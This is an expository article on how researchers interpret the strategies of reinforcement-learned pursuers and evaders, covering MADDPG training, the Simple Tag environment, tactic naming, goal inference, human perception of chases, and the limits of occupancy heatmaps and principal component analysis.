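# Interpreting the Strategies of Reinforcement-Learned Agents in Pursuit-Evasion Games

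## Pursuit-evasion games and the agents trained to play them

In a pursuit-evasion game, one or more pursuers try to catch one or more evaders. Mathematicians have studied these games since the early 1950s, at first with missiles and aircraft in mind, and biologists and roboticists later took them up. More recently, researchers have trained agents to play them by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. The trained agents often play well, but each is controlled by a neural network, thousands of numbers that turn its observations into movements, and nobody can work out an agent's strategy just by reading those numbers. Interpreting such an agent means finding a description of its play that people can understand and test.

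A pursuit-evasion game has players, an arena, limits on how fast each player can move and turn, a rule for what counts as capture, and a payoff. In a very simple example, one pursuer chases one evader on an unbounded plane, and both can turn instantly. The evader runs at 1 metre per second and the pursuer at 1.25. They start 10 metres apart, and capture happens when they meet. The payoff is the time until capture, which the pursuer tries to shorten and the evader to lengthen. If the pursuer always heads straight for the evader, and the evader runs at an angle θ to the line leading directly away, the gap shrinks at 1.25 − cos θ metres per second. That rate is smallest when θ is zero, so the evader should run directly away, and capture then comes after 10/0.25 = 40 seconds. The pursuer cannot do better, since any other heading would close the gap more slowly. In *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion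 Differential Games*, Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia (2020) give the general capture time as the starting distance divided by one less than the speed ratio, with the evader's speed as the unit. A pair of strategies is a saddle point if neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, and the resulting payoff is the value of the game.

### From differential games to a learning task

The theory began with Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, who wrote a series of memoranda on what he called differential games. In these games, differential equations govern how the players' positions change. He revised four of the memoranda as the opening chapters of his book *Differential games* (1965). In his best-known problem, the homicidal chauffeur, a fast car that turns badly chases a slow pedestrian who turns at will. The problem is to determine when the driver can guarantee a hit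 and when the pedestrian can dodge forever. The main tool is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation. *Fast and the Furious* (Smithline, 2025) explains that its solution is a value function, which gives the numerical outcome of the pursuit from each state of the game when both sides play as well as possible. A player can work out the best move from the function's slope, and a pursuer who follows it has a guarantee that holds whatever the evader does.

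Weintraub and colleagues fully solve the game with two fast pursuers and one slow evader, but closed-form solutions become scarce as players and constraints are added. *Encirclement Guaranteed Finite-Time Capture against Unknown Evader Strategies* (2026) covers any number of pursuers against an evader whose current speed and heading they do not know. It assumes that the pursuers know the evader's top speed and that the evader starts inside the ring they form.

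A lone pursuer on an open plane cannot catch a faster evader, which can widen the gap by running directly away. Capture requires several pursuers, a bounded arena, or both. *Group chasing tactics*, a model from 2017, used hand-written rules for this case, including one for predicting where the prey is going. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Pursuit using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), De Souza, Newbury and colleagues instead trained the pursuers, while the evader followed fixed paths or a simple rule of repulsion. Up to eight pursuers, moving 10 pixels per time step, chased an evader that moved up to 20, inside a circular arena 430 pixels in radius. A pursuer captured the evader by coming within 30 pixels of it, and the pursuers failed if none did so within 500 steps. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026),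 both sides learn, with three simulated drones chasing a fourth.

### How the agents learn

A policy is the rule that turns what an agent observes into an action. An episode is one game, from its start to capture or the time limit. At every step the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative, and training adjusts the weights of the policy's network to raise the expected total over an episode. A reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power *t*, where γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, set γ at 0.95, so a capture twenty steps away is worth about 36 per cent of an immediate one.

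Several parts of training are random, including the network's initial weights, the players' starting positions and the moves agents make to explore. The computer generates all these random choices from a number called the training seed. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies that play quite differently. Games played by one trained network are therefore good evidence about that network but much weaker evidence about what the game or the algorithm tends to produce. Lowe and colleagues used only three seeds for their chasing game.

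Training several agents at once is also difficult because each agent's environment includes the others, whose policies keep changing. A turn that worked for an evader a thousand episodes ago may now lead into a trap. Lowe and colleagues designed MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient) to cope with this, and many later studies of learned pursuit use it. The algorithm gives every agent two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the agent's policy and takes only that agent's own observation as input. The critic takes the observations and actions of all the agents and estimates the agent's future reward. A given state and set of actions lead to the same next state whichever policies chose the actions, so including every agent's actions in the input keeps the changing policies from spoiling the critic's estimates.

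Training then runs in a loop:

1. The agents play, with some random noise added to their actions, and the program stores each step in a memory that holds up to a million of them.
2. The program draws a random batch from the memory. For each stored step it computes a target, *r* + γ*Q*′, where *r* is the reward the agent received and *Q*′ is a slowly updated copy of the critic's estimate for the next step. It adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between estimate and target.
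3. It adjusts the actor in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate.

After training, the actors play without the critics. Researchers call this centralised training with decentralised execution. Because each agent has its own critic, pursuers and evader can have opposed rewards, and *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) notes the same feature in a later algorithm, MAPPO. But a critic's input grows with every agent added, and Fernandez, Asher and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Coordination for Strategic Maneuver with a Survey of Reinforcement Learning*, judge that MADDPG does not scale well past a dozen agents.

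The split between actor and critic makes the play easier to interpret, because during a game the pursuers follow no common plan and exchange no messages unless the designer has given them a channel. If one pursuer seems to hang back while another attacks, it is responding to positions and velocities in its own observation, using weights learned while its partners were also learning. A learned policy has no guarantee comparable to the one Isaacs's theory offers, and Lowe and colleagues point out that an agent in a competitive game can overfit to the opponents it trained against and fail when they change.

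### The particle environment

The same group released the simulated world in which much of this research takes place. Its players are discs that accelerate and bump into one another on a plane. It is now maintained in the MPE2 package, and its chasing game is called *Simple Tag*. By default, the game has two round obstacles and lasts 25 steps, and at each step a player either does nothing or pushes left, right, up or down. The remaining figures come from the source code in PettingZoo, the library that previously housed the game.

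| | Pursuer | Evader |
|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 3 | 1 |
| Top speed | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Acceleration | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Radius | 0.075 | 0.05 |
| Numbers in its observation | 16 | 14 |
| Reward for a touch | +10 | −10 |

The evader observes 14 numbers: its own velocity and position, and the relative positions of the two obstacles and three pursuers, with two numbers for each. A pursuer observes two more numbers, which give the evader's velocity. The evader's network therefore receives the pursuers' positions but not their velocities. A critic that takes in everything receives all four players' observations, 62 numbers in total, plus their actions.

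A touch, or "capture", occurs when the centres of two opposing discs come closer than 0.125. By default it does not end the game, so the pursuers keep scoring for as long as they can keep touching the evader. All three pursuers receive the 10 points, whichever of them made contact. The playing area has no wall. Players start between −1 and +1 on each axis, and only the evader is penalised for straying. Its penalty applies at each step when either of its coordinates exceeds 0.9 in absolute value, reaches 1 at the nominal edge, and rises to at most 10 beyond it. The code also includes an optional reward for keeping one's distance, but this is switched off in the standard game, so the evader learns only from touches and the boundary penalty.

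Speed strongly affects the outcome of this game. When Lowe and colleagues trained both sides with MADDPG, three pursuers touched an evader 30 per cent faster than them an average of 11.0 times per episode. The average fell to 0.202 when the evader was twice as fast as the pursuers. Researchers still use the game, though they often alter it. In 2025, Smithline adapted it for players that follow hand-written control rules, to study where pursuers should stand before any evader appears.

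### Policy, behaviour and strategy

Writers on trained agents often use "policy", "behaviour" and "strategy" loosely, but the differences matter here. The policy is the network, and a researcher who has the file can compute its action exactly for any observation. Behaviour is a pattern visible in trajectories, the records of where the agents went. It depends on the policy, but also on the opponents, the arena and the starting positions. A strategy is a regular way in which a policy responds to situations, such as heading for the widest gap between two pursuers. Researchers can't observe a strategy directly, so they infer it from behaviour, and the inference can be wrong.

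Sharma, Zaroukian and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Behaviors in Multi-Agent Target Acquisition*, used MADDPG to train three pursuers and one evader in a version of the particle environment without obstacles. They then tested the evader against its training partners and against pursuers that followed simple scripts. It circled in both cases, but its average distance from the middle of its own track was between 0.75 and 0.85 against the trained pursuers and between 0.5 and 0.55 against the scripted ones. The evader had stopped learning, so its behaviour changed while its policy stayed the same. It is unclear whether its strategy also changed. Sharma and colleagues write of a circling strategy, "or perhaps pair of strategies", and elsewhere call the same thing a behaviour. An evader with two separate routines could produce these radii, but so could an evader with one fixed rule for keeping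 clear of pursuers, if the scripted pursuers stood in different places.

### What the agent does, and two senses of why

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by what they explain and how. *BXRL* (2026) combines several such classification schemes and distinguishes explanations of single actions, whole policies, an agent's objectives and how the agent learned. It argues that a policy is too broad a target because it determines everything the agent does in every state, and proposes explaining particular behaviours instead. This suits pursuit games, where people are usually puzzled by a pattern such as circling.

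For any such pattern, we can ask what the agent does, which inputs cause it to act that way, and what goal, if any, best explains the behavior. The last two questions are both about why the agent acts as it does, but answering one may not answer the other. The circling evader's radii and a map of its positions show what it does, at least against these opponents, but not which inputs cause it. The network might steer mainly by its own position, following a track that it would also follow on an empty field. It might instead turn across the line to the nearest pursuer, or respond to all three pursuers at once. The change of radius is evidence against a rule that ignores the pursuers, but it is not conclusive. Touching discs push each other, and the trained pursuers touched this evader about a hundred times per episode, so contact could also have changed the radius. Distinguishing these possibilities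 requires an intervention, such as moving one pursuer in the evader's observation while holding everything else fixed and checking whether the action changes.

Even if such a test showed that the position of the nearest pursuer drives the turning, the evader's goal would still be in doubt. It might be to avoid touches, to stay as far as possible from the nearest pursuer, or to keep moving without leaving the arena. Each of these goals could produce much the same loop. If Sharma and colleagues kept the standard boundary penalty, that penalty could explain the wider circle, since a loop of radius 0.8 around the centre stays just inside the line at 0.9 where the penalty begins.

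Knowing the reward that researchers wrote does not settle what a trained agent's goal is. Training uses the reward to select a policy, but the finished policy receives no reward and need not contain any representation of it. *Understanding the Unforeseen via the Intentional Stance* (2022) makes this point using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a thing by crediting it with beliefs and desires. One can classify an agent's behaviour without finding the rationale behind it, and an agent that learned its behaviour may be unaware of any rationale. Describing an agent in terms of goals can still be useful. *Agents and Devices* (2018) gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, whose policy network plays at a high level even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of the network is a huge list of weights, whereas "it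 wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal of its behaviour. For a thermostat, the two kinds of description are about equally simple. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) holds that a system can in general be read as an agent in many different ways.

Inverse reinforcement learning aims to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains why behaviour in one fixed environment cannot determine that reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the observed one. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change the behaviour, and two substantially different rewards may both make the observed behaviour optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that this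 ambiguity can remain even with infinitely many observations. It matters little for predicting the agent in the environment where it was observed. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), it becomes a problem when someone applies the inferred reward to a new environment, which for an evader could mean a larger arena or a fourth pursuer.

Researchers have nevertheless proposed ways to test goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a candidate goal by how well it predicts the policy's actions, allowing for agents at any level of competence. The paper notes that a policy that reliably does the worst thing for a goal can score as high as one that reliably does the best, so an evader that always ran into its pursuers could count as strongly directed with respect to touches. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes fixing an outcome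 in advance and treating it as intended if the agent adapts. This test is sharper, but it needs an agent that can adapt to the change, and a trained evader policy can respond only to what reaches its inputs. If a researcher switched off touching, so that the pursuers passed through the evader, its observations would not show that the rule had changed. The evader would presumably keep circling, whatever its goal had been, and the researcher would have to retrain it under the new rule to learn more.

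## Watching games and naming what the agents do

The most common way to interpret learned pursuit is to replay some games, look for patterns and name them. This requires no access to the network, and papers on new training methods often end with about a page of this analysis, after the capture rates. The names tend to imply a purpose. For example, saying that the pursuers ambushed the evader describes where they went, but also suggests that they meant to trap it.

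### Tactics named from snapshots

De Souza and colleagues named three tactics and illustrated each with three snapshots from a single game. In "splitting up", three pursuers form two groups, drive the evader towards the wall and close in from opposite sides. In "ambushing", eight pursuers form a circle around the evader and approach from all directions, using the wall less. In "stalking", which appeared when three pursuers could control their speed as well as their heading, the pursuers move towards the evader, slow down, and wait before closing in.

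The paper doesn't count how often any of these behaviors occurred. It reports that splitting up was more common with few pursuers, that ambushing was more common with many, and that pursuers "often" stalked. The team ran 100 games at each of seven evader speeds, so it could have counted the behaviors across hundreds of games.

The reward fairly directly encourages at least one of the tactics, splitting up, although De Souza and colleagues call it emergent. At every step before capture, each pursuer loses 0.002 points per pixel of distance from the evader, plus 0.1 times a formation score that is higher when the group is poorly spread out. The score is the sum of 1 + cos θ over every pursuer except the one nearest the evader, divided by the number of pursuers, where θ is the angle between that pursuer and the nearest one as seen from the evader. A pursuer right beside the nearest one adds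 2 to the sum, and one directly opposite adds nothing. In an even ring of three, the other two pursuers add 0.5 each. The best arrangement puts both of them directly opposite the nearest one, where they add nothing. This pincer, with one pursuer on one side and two on the other, looks very much like splitting up.

The ring of eight fits the formula less well. It scores better than eight pursuers bunched on one side, but seven pursuers opposite the eighth would score better still. De Souza and colleagues also trained pursuers without the formation score, but they compared only how often and how fast those pursuers made captures, so it is unclear whether those pursuers also split up.

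Stalking might have a mechanical explanation. A pursuer can turn by at most π/10 radians per step, so at its full speed of 10 pixels per step its tightest circle has a radius of about 32 pixels, slightly more than the capture distance. At half speed the radius is about 16 pixels. A pursuer that slows down near the evader may be waiting for an opportunity, or it may just be slowing down to turn more sharply.

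### Reporting that a tactic is rare

In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, July 2026), by contrast, the three simulated drones relied on interception attempts in quick succession and seldom surrounded the evader. One drone sped up to strike first while the other two approached more slowly, ready for a second try.

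Gavin and Bronz support "seldom" with a single sentence saying that the number of such episodes is low. They give no figure, do not define encirclement, and do not say how many games they watched or how they chose them. They were far more exact about outcomes, running 10,000 games for each of 35 pairings of pursuers and evaders. They report, for instance, that their best pursuers caught their best evader in 88.4 per cent of games and that crashes ended another 8.2 per cent.

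Counting encirclements would have required a definition, which is not obvious in this game. Three pursuers can surround an evader in two dimensions, but in three they form only a flat triangle, which encloses no space. A researcher might count a game if, seen from above, the angles around the evader between neighbouring pursuers all stay at or below 150 degrees for half a second. A short program could then apply the rule to all 10,000 games, and readers could check how much the count depends on the chosen angle.

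Watching a handful of games is a poor way to learn how common a tactic is. If someone watches twenty randomly chosen games and sees no encirclement, the tactic could still occur in 14 per cent of all games, because a tactic that common would be absent from about one in twenty such samples. Games that a researcher picked because they illustrate a tactic can't be used to estimate how common it is.

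Gavin and Bronz suggest two reasons why encirclement was rare. Early in training, the evader was easier to catch by direct interception, and the pursuers may have been slow to move on from that tactic. Alternatively, the evader had little room to escape, because a penalty kept it inside a volume of 12 by 12 by 6 metres in the middle of a much larger arena. They think a bigger arena might lead to more encirclement, but they did not train agents in one.

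The names are also unreliable across papers. Gavin and Bronz would use the term "encirclement" for what de Souza and colleagues call an ambush, and the two drones that hang back for a second attempt look rather like the stalking pursuers from 2020.

### What measurement added in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) combined naming what the agents did with measurement. They trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers scored by keeping a hider in sight rather than by capturing one. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

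Baker and colleagues named six strategies, in the order they appeared. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together into forts and locking them in place. About 75 million games later, the seekers were using ramps to jump into the forts. After another 10 million, the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected no further strategies. But by 380 million games, the seekers were climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the fort. The simulator allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders responded by locking every box before building a fort.

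Box surfing is a good argument for watching games. Nobody would have written a program to count it before seeing it happen.

The team also tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved and how many of them the agents locked, averaged over three training runs. Unlike a few clips, these figures show when the changes happened and that they were general. When forts appeared, hiders moved and locked many more boxes during the preparation phase. When seekers began using ramps, the ramps moved more in the main phase. Box surfing, though, brought only a slight rise in box movement, which could have had many other causes. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that such statistics can be ambiguous, since the total distance an object moved does not indicate its direction. Reward was no easier to interpret, since the hiders' reward continued to fall even after they had learned to counter box surfing.

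Teams of two hiders locked 25 per cent more boxes during preparation than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more. This is weaker evidence of a division of labour than Baker and colleagues take it to be, because two hiders who ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one.

The strategies also depended on the training conditions. When the team trained one hider against one seeker without walls, only two stages appeared. The hider carried boxes around as shields and built nothing.

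Baker and colleagues then tested whether what the agents had learned would help them on other tasks. They retrained hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents first rewarded for exploring. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the agents first rewarded for exploring at keeping count of boxes that had gone out of sight.

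The fifth task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, which seems similar to how the hiders enclosed themselves with boxes. The hiders learned it a little more slowly than agents that started from random weights, and reached the same level. On the two building tasks, agents taken from the first phase of training, before any use of boxes or ramps, did about as well as agents from later phases. Baker and colleagues suspect that the network's skills are too entangled for retraining to reuse easily. They also reset the network's last layer for the test, which may have erased part of what the agents had learned. Still, the result on the shelter task is evidence against taking "fort building" to mean a general ability to build shelters.

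### How people recognise a chase

Another difficulty with watching comes from the viewer. Varrier and Finn (2026) note that most people who watch simple shapes move around a screen explain the motion by goals, beliefs and desires, even if nobody asks them to. Psychologists have known this since at least 1944, when Heider and Simmel published an experiment on it.

In *Realistic and complex visual chasing behaviors trigger the perception of intentionality*, Ji, Ward and Green (2023) measured how well people can pick out a pursuer. In their first experiment, research assistants steered an evader with a keyboard. The pursuer was either a program that recalculated its direction at every step to head as directly as it could for the evader, or a second assistant who was trying to catch the first. The pursuer looked identical to 19 other white discs, which wandered at random. The experimenters showed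 72 recordings to 81 viewers, who had to identify the pursuer. Viewers found the program 46 per cent of the time and the human pursuer 27 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

The second experiment compared three programmed pursuers. All were slower than the evader, which circled the edge of the screen. The interception and mimicking programs switched to direct pursuit once they were close to the evader.

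| Pursuer's rule | Evader caught in simulation | How well 42 viewers recognised the pursuer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: head for the evader's current position | 37.6% | Best |
| Interception: head for a point on its predicted path | 84.9% | Second |
| Mimicking: copy its movements | 99.4% | Worst |

Viewers did better than chance with all three, but the more effective the pursuer, the less often they recognised it. Ji and colleagues suggest that people look for a distance between pursuer and evader that keeps shrinking. The mimicking pursuer often moved away from the evader, and some of the human players had waited for the evader to come to them. A learned pursuer that is slower than its target has to cut it off or wait for it, so someone who looks for tactics by eye is likely to notice direct chasing and miss some of the behaviour that leads to captures.

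Two controls show that people recognise pursuit from a visible relation between two moving discs, without access to the process that moves either of them. In the second experiment, most of the background discs also followed the direct rule, each chasing its own invisible evader, and viewers still picked out the real pursuer. In a later experiment, Ji and colleagues hid the real evader too. The pursuer moved exactly as before, but 45 viewers did no better than guessing. Viewers also rarely mistook correlated motion for pursuit. One disc in each display chased a mirror image of the evader, so its motion was as closely tied to the evader's as the pursuer's was, but viewers chose it in only 0.55 per cent of their errors.

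These viewers knew that every recording contained a pursuer, so the experiments do not show how readily people see a chase where there is none. Castiello, Ongchoco and colleagues (2024), in *Paranoid and Teleological Thinking give rise to distinct Social Hallucinations in Vision*, included displays without a chase. Across five online studies, people who scored higher for paranoia, or for a tendency to see purpose in events, were more likely to report a chase that was not there. They were also more confident when they picked out a disc in those displays, so a viewer's confidence does not guarantee that the pattern is real.

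### Coordination from simple rules

Even when a pattern is real and properly counted, it may not have the explanation that its name suggests. De Souza and colleagues compared their circle of eight to pack behaviour in an earlier simulation, reported in *Wolf-Pack (Canis lupus) Hunting Strategies Emerge From Simple Rules in Computational Simulations* (Muro, Escobedo and colleagues, 2011). Every simulated wolf followed the same two rules. It moved towards the prey until it reached a safe distance, and once close to the prey it moved away from the other wolves. These rules were enough to make the pack track, pursue and encircle the prey. When the prey tried to break away, one wolf sometimes circled around and appeared to set up an ambush, although the wolves did not communicate (Discover, *Wolves May Not Need to be Smart to Hunt in Packs*). *Group size, individual role differentiation and effectiveness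 of cooperation* (Escobedo, Muro and colleagues, 2014) obtained realistic packs from particles that attract and repel one another, without any attraction between the wolves themselves.

Trained agents can look more elaborate than they are. *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* reports that seemingly elaborate coordination can come from a fairly simple mapping from states to actions. In that study, the mapping also worked against prey controlled by people.

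This does not prove that the eight pursuers follow two rules. They could also be anticipating the evader's path, because they observe how fast its distance and bearing are changing. Snapshots of a closing circle fit either explanation, and most ordinary games probably do too. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by stopping a game halfway and moving one pursuer to open a gap behind the fleeing evader. Pursuers that only keep their distance from one another should spread out to fill the gap, while pursuers that anticipate the evader should leave it open and block the way ahead.

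## What a heatmap of positions keeps and what it loses

Researchers who do not trust their visual impressions of an agent's behavior can measure it instead, and the easiest thing to measure is where the agent was. They usually plot this as an occupancy heatmap, a grid over the arena in which brighter cells show where the agent spent more time. A heatmap requires only recorded positions, and one image can cover a thousand games.

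### Building the map

Take a square arena that runs from −1 to 1 on each axis, and a game of 1,000 time steps.

1. Divide the arena into equal cells. On a 5×5 grid each cell is 0.4 wide.
2. At every step, find the cell that contains the agent and add one to its count. An evader at (0.31, −0.72) is in the bottom row, fourth column from the left.
3. Divide every count by 1,000. The cells now add up to 1, which makes long and short games comparable.
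4. Write the rows one after another as a single list, here a vector of 25 numbers.

Sharma and colleagues built such vectors for single games at three sizes, with 25, 400 and 10,000 numbers. The standard version of *Simple Tag* has no wall, so anyone who builds one also has to decide how to handle steps outside the square. Dropping those steps would remove the moments when the pursuers drove the evader out of the square.

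The last step of the recipe loses information, because the list does not record which cells were neighbours. Suppose an evader spends one whole game in the bottom-left cell, another in the cell beside it, and a third in the top-right corner. The straight-line distance between the vectors is √2 for every pair of games, although the first two games are nearly the same. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) describes this weakness in measures that compare two distributions point by point. It surveys an alternative, optimal transport, which measures the work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if they were piles of sand. By that measure the first two games are 0.4 apart, and the first and third are 2.26 apart.

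### Occupancy and the policy behind it

A heatmap estimates one part of something larger, the policy's occupancy measure. For a state *s* and an action *a*, this is

ρ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^*t* P(*s*ₜ = *s*, *a*ₜ = *a*),

where the sum runs over all time steps *t* from zero, P is the probability that the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a* at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor. The factor 1 − γ makes the total equal 1. For games of fixed length, researchers often drop the discount and use the plain share of steps.

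Anyone who knew the whole occupancy measure could read the policy off it. Adding up ρ(*s*, *a*) over all actions gives ρ(*s*), the share of time spent in the state, and then

π(*a* | *s*) = ρ(*s*, *a*) / ρ(*s*) wherever ρ(*s*) is above zero.

If a game is in some state 2 per cent of the time, and is in that state with the evader pushing left 1.5 per cent of the time, then the policy pushes left there with probability 1.5/2 = 0.75. The division works because the policy is Markov, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. The joint frequency of state and action is therefore the state's frequency ρ(*s*) times π(*a* | *s*), and dividing by ρ(*s*) leaves π(*a* | *s*).

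Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that in games with several players, two sets of policies with the same occupancy over states and joint actions visit the same states and act identically in them. Occupancy doesn't show how players would act in states they never visit, so if an evader always keeps to its loop, its occupancy doesn't show what it would do in a corner.

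The result no longer holds if the actions are left out, even when the players visit every state. Bergerault and colleagues give an example with three states and two players who share a reward and have two actions each. If both players always choose the first action, the average reward is 2/3 per step. If one of them always chooses the second action instead, the average reward is −1 per step. The game spends a third of its time in each state in both cases, so a map of states would be the same.

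Even the full occupancy measure loses the order of events. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that, under mild conditions, any policy with memory has the same occupancy as some memoryless policy. Their example has a single state and two actions, stay and quit. A policy that stays three times and then quits always plays games of four steps. A memoryless policy that quits with probability 1/4 at every step has the same occupancy, but only about one in ten of its games lasts exactly four steps.

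Without obstacles, the evader in *Simple Tag* observes ten numbers. A position heatmap keeps only the two for the evader's position and adds together all the situations that differ in the other eight. It also leaves out the evader's actions, so the policy can't be recovered from it. Counting actions and all ten numbers would not help much either. With only five bins per number, the table would have 9.8 million cells for the observations alone, and a million recorded steps would put an average of 0.1 in each.

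Like any record of behaviour, the occupancy measure also depends on the opponents. Bergerault and colleagues point out that once the other players' policies are fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the evader's problem changes with the pursuers' policies.

### Different games, same map

Playing a recording backwards doesn't change any of its position counts. An evader that circles clockwise therefore leaves the same heatmap as one that runs the same track anticlockwise, or one that reverses direction after every lap. Zhu and colleagues call this kind of record a "bag of states", since it lists the states that appeared but not their order.

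Combining games in one heatmap creates more ambiguity. A bright ring on a map of 1,000 games could come from an evader that circled in every game, or from one that ran to a different point on the ring each time and stayed there. Maps of a few single games would show which it did.

Combining agents in one map has a similar effect. *Learning to Lead Themselves* (2025), a study of cooperating agents, maps all agents' visits over 100 episodes together and concludes that the agents sweep the space efficiently and have partly specialised. But the combined map can look the same whether each agent covers its own third of the space or every agent covers all of it. Showing specialisation would require a separate map for each agent.

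One simple fix is to count moves as well as positions. A 5×5 grid has 625 ordered pairs of cells, and a program can count how often the agent went from the first cell of each pair to the second. Clockwise and anticlockwise loops then give different counts.

A heatmap may be enough to answer simple questions about where an agent goes. *HASARD* (2025), a set of test environments for safe reinforcement learning, notes that policies can behave differently and still earn the same reward and cost. Its heatmaps of one environment show one agent repeatedly circling the area to collect items and another often crossing the centre. Empty cells are also informative. If an evader never entered the middle of the arena in a thousand games, it was not wandering evenly over the whole arena.

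### Choosing the size of the cells

How fine should the grid be? Suppose an agent's position at each step were an independent random draw, with every part of the arena equally likely. A game of 1,000 steps would then give these figures:

| Grid | Cell width | Average count per cell | Typical random variation | Cells left empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×5 | 0.4 | 40 | ±6 | None |
| 20×20 | 0.1 | 2.5 | ±1.6 | About 33 of 400 |
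| 100×100 | 0.02 | 0.1 | ±0.3 | About 9,050 of 10,000 |

On the finest grid, two games by this agent would each touch about 950 cells but share only about 90. Anyone comparing the two vectors would think the agent had behaved differently, although the games differ only by chance. The problem is milder for an agent that keeps to a narrow track. A perfect circle of radius 0.5 crosses about 200 of the 10,000 cells, which leaves about five steps for each, but a sideways shift of 0.02 would still move much of the track into new cells.

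For 10,000 independent draws from a two-dimensional bell curve, the method in *Optimal Data-Based Binning for Histograms* chose a 12×14 grid, or about 60 draws per cell. A much finer grid mostly showed random variation. The best grid depends on the shape of the data, but at 60 steps per cell, a 1,000-step game would support only about 17 cells.

Even that is probably generous, because an agent can't get far in one step, so its successive positions are not independent. Ecologists who track animals have the same problem, and *Too Few, Too Many, or Just Right?* warns that methods that treat successive locations as independent can give biased estimates of the space an animal uses. According to *Clarifying space use concepts in ecology*, the effective sample size is roughly the number of times the animal crossed its range. If an evader takes 50 steps to cross its range, a game of 1,000 steps gives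 about 20 effective observations, fewer than the cells of a 5×5 grid. An agent that circles very regularly is an exception, since each lap covers the whole track again.

More games help more than longer vectors do. A thousand games of 1,000 steps put an average of 100 steps in each cell of the 100×100 grid, enough for a detailed picture of the evader's play as a whole, but the grid is too fine for the vectors of single games. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the underlying distinction between the empirical distribution of states from a finite number of episodes and the distribution that the policy would produce in the long run.

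A heatmap with coarse cells does not show movement within a cell. An evader that stands still at the centre and one that runs tight loops of radius 0.15 around it both spend all 1,000 steps in the middle cell of the 5×5 grid. The grid is sufficient for larger movements. An evader that loops around the centre at radius 0.5 never enters the outermost 16 cells, while one that loops at radius 0.8 spends about 92 per cent of its time in them.

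### Principal component analysis

Twenty-five numbers per game are too many to plot directly, so researchers often compress them with principal component analysis. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) explain the method in *Principal component analysis*. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the original numbers that varies most across the data, given that the squares of the weights add up to 1. Each later component is the weighted sum with the most variance among those uncorrelated with the earlier components. Each component's weights form an eigenvector of the data's covariance matrix, and the corresponding eigenvalue is the component's variance. Dividing that eigenvalue by the sum of all the eigenvalues gives the share of variance the component explains.

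With heatmap vectors, the first component might have positive weights on the outer cells and negative weights on the inner ones. A game's score would then measure how widely the evader ranged.

When the first few components explain a high share of the variance, a plot of them represents the vectors faithfully. The plot may still fail to separate the classes a researcher cares about, such as games against different teams of pursuers, because the calculation never uses the labels. For example, a researcher might take two uncorrelated measurements from equal numbers of games against two teams. The first is the percentage of time the evader spent on the left, which depends on random starting positions and has a standard deviation of 10 against either team. The second is the percentage of time it spent in one particular cell, which averages 1 against the first team and 2 against the second, with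 a standard deviation of 0.1 within each. The variances are 100 and 0.26. The first component explains 99.7 per cent of the total variance but is useless for identifying the team, which the second component identifies almost perfectly.

Real data can behave similarly. Jolliffe and Cadima analyse nine measurements of 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal. The first component is overall size and explains 78.8 per cent of the variance, but the compact cluster that probably represents a single species is separated from the other teeth along the second, which explains 16.7 per cent. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics* reports on the body shapes of 100 men and 100 women. A classifier assigned the right sex in 64 per cent of cases using the first two components, and in over 80 per cent using more. The review also tried a variant of the analysis designed to find differences between group averages.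 It slightly separated two groups of women even though they had been split at random.

Sharma and colleagues report over 95 per cent of variance explained on their 5×5 grid and less on finer ones, but these figures alone do not show that the coarse grid separates the pursuer teams better. Random noise in thousands of small cells adds variance in many directions, which lowers the share explained even if the teams remain just as different. A plot with the labels added, or a classifier, can be used to check whether the teams separate.

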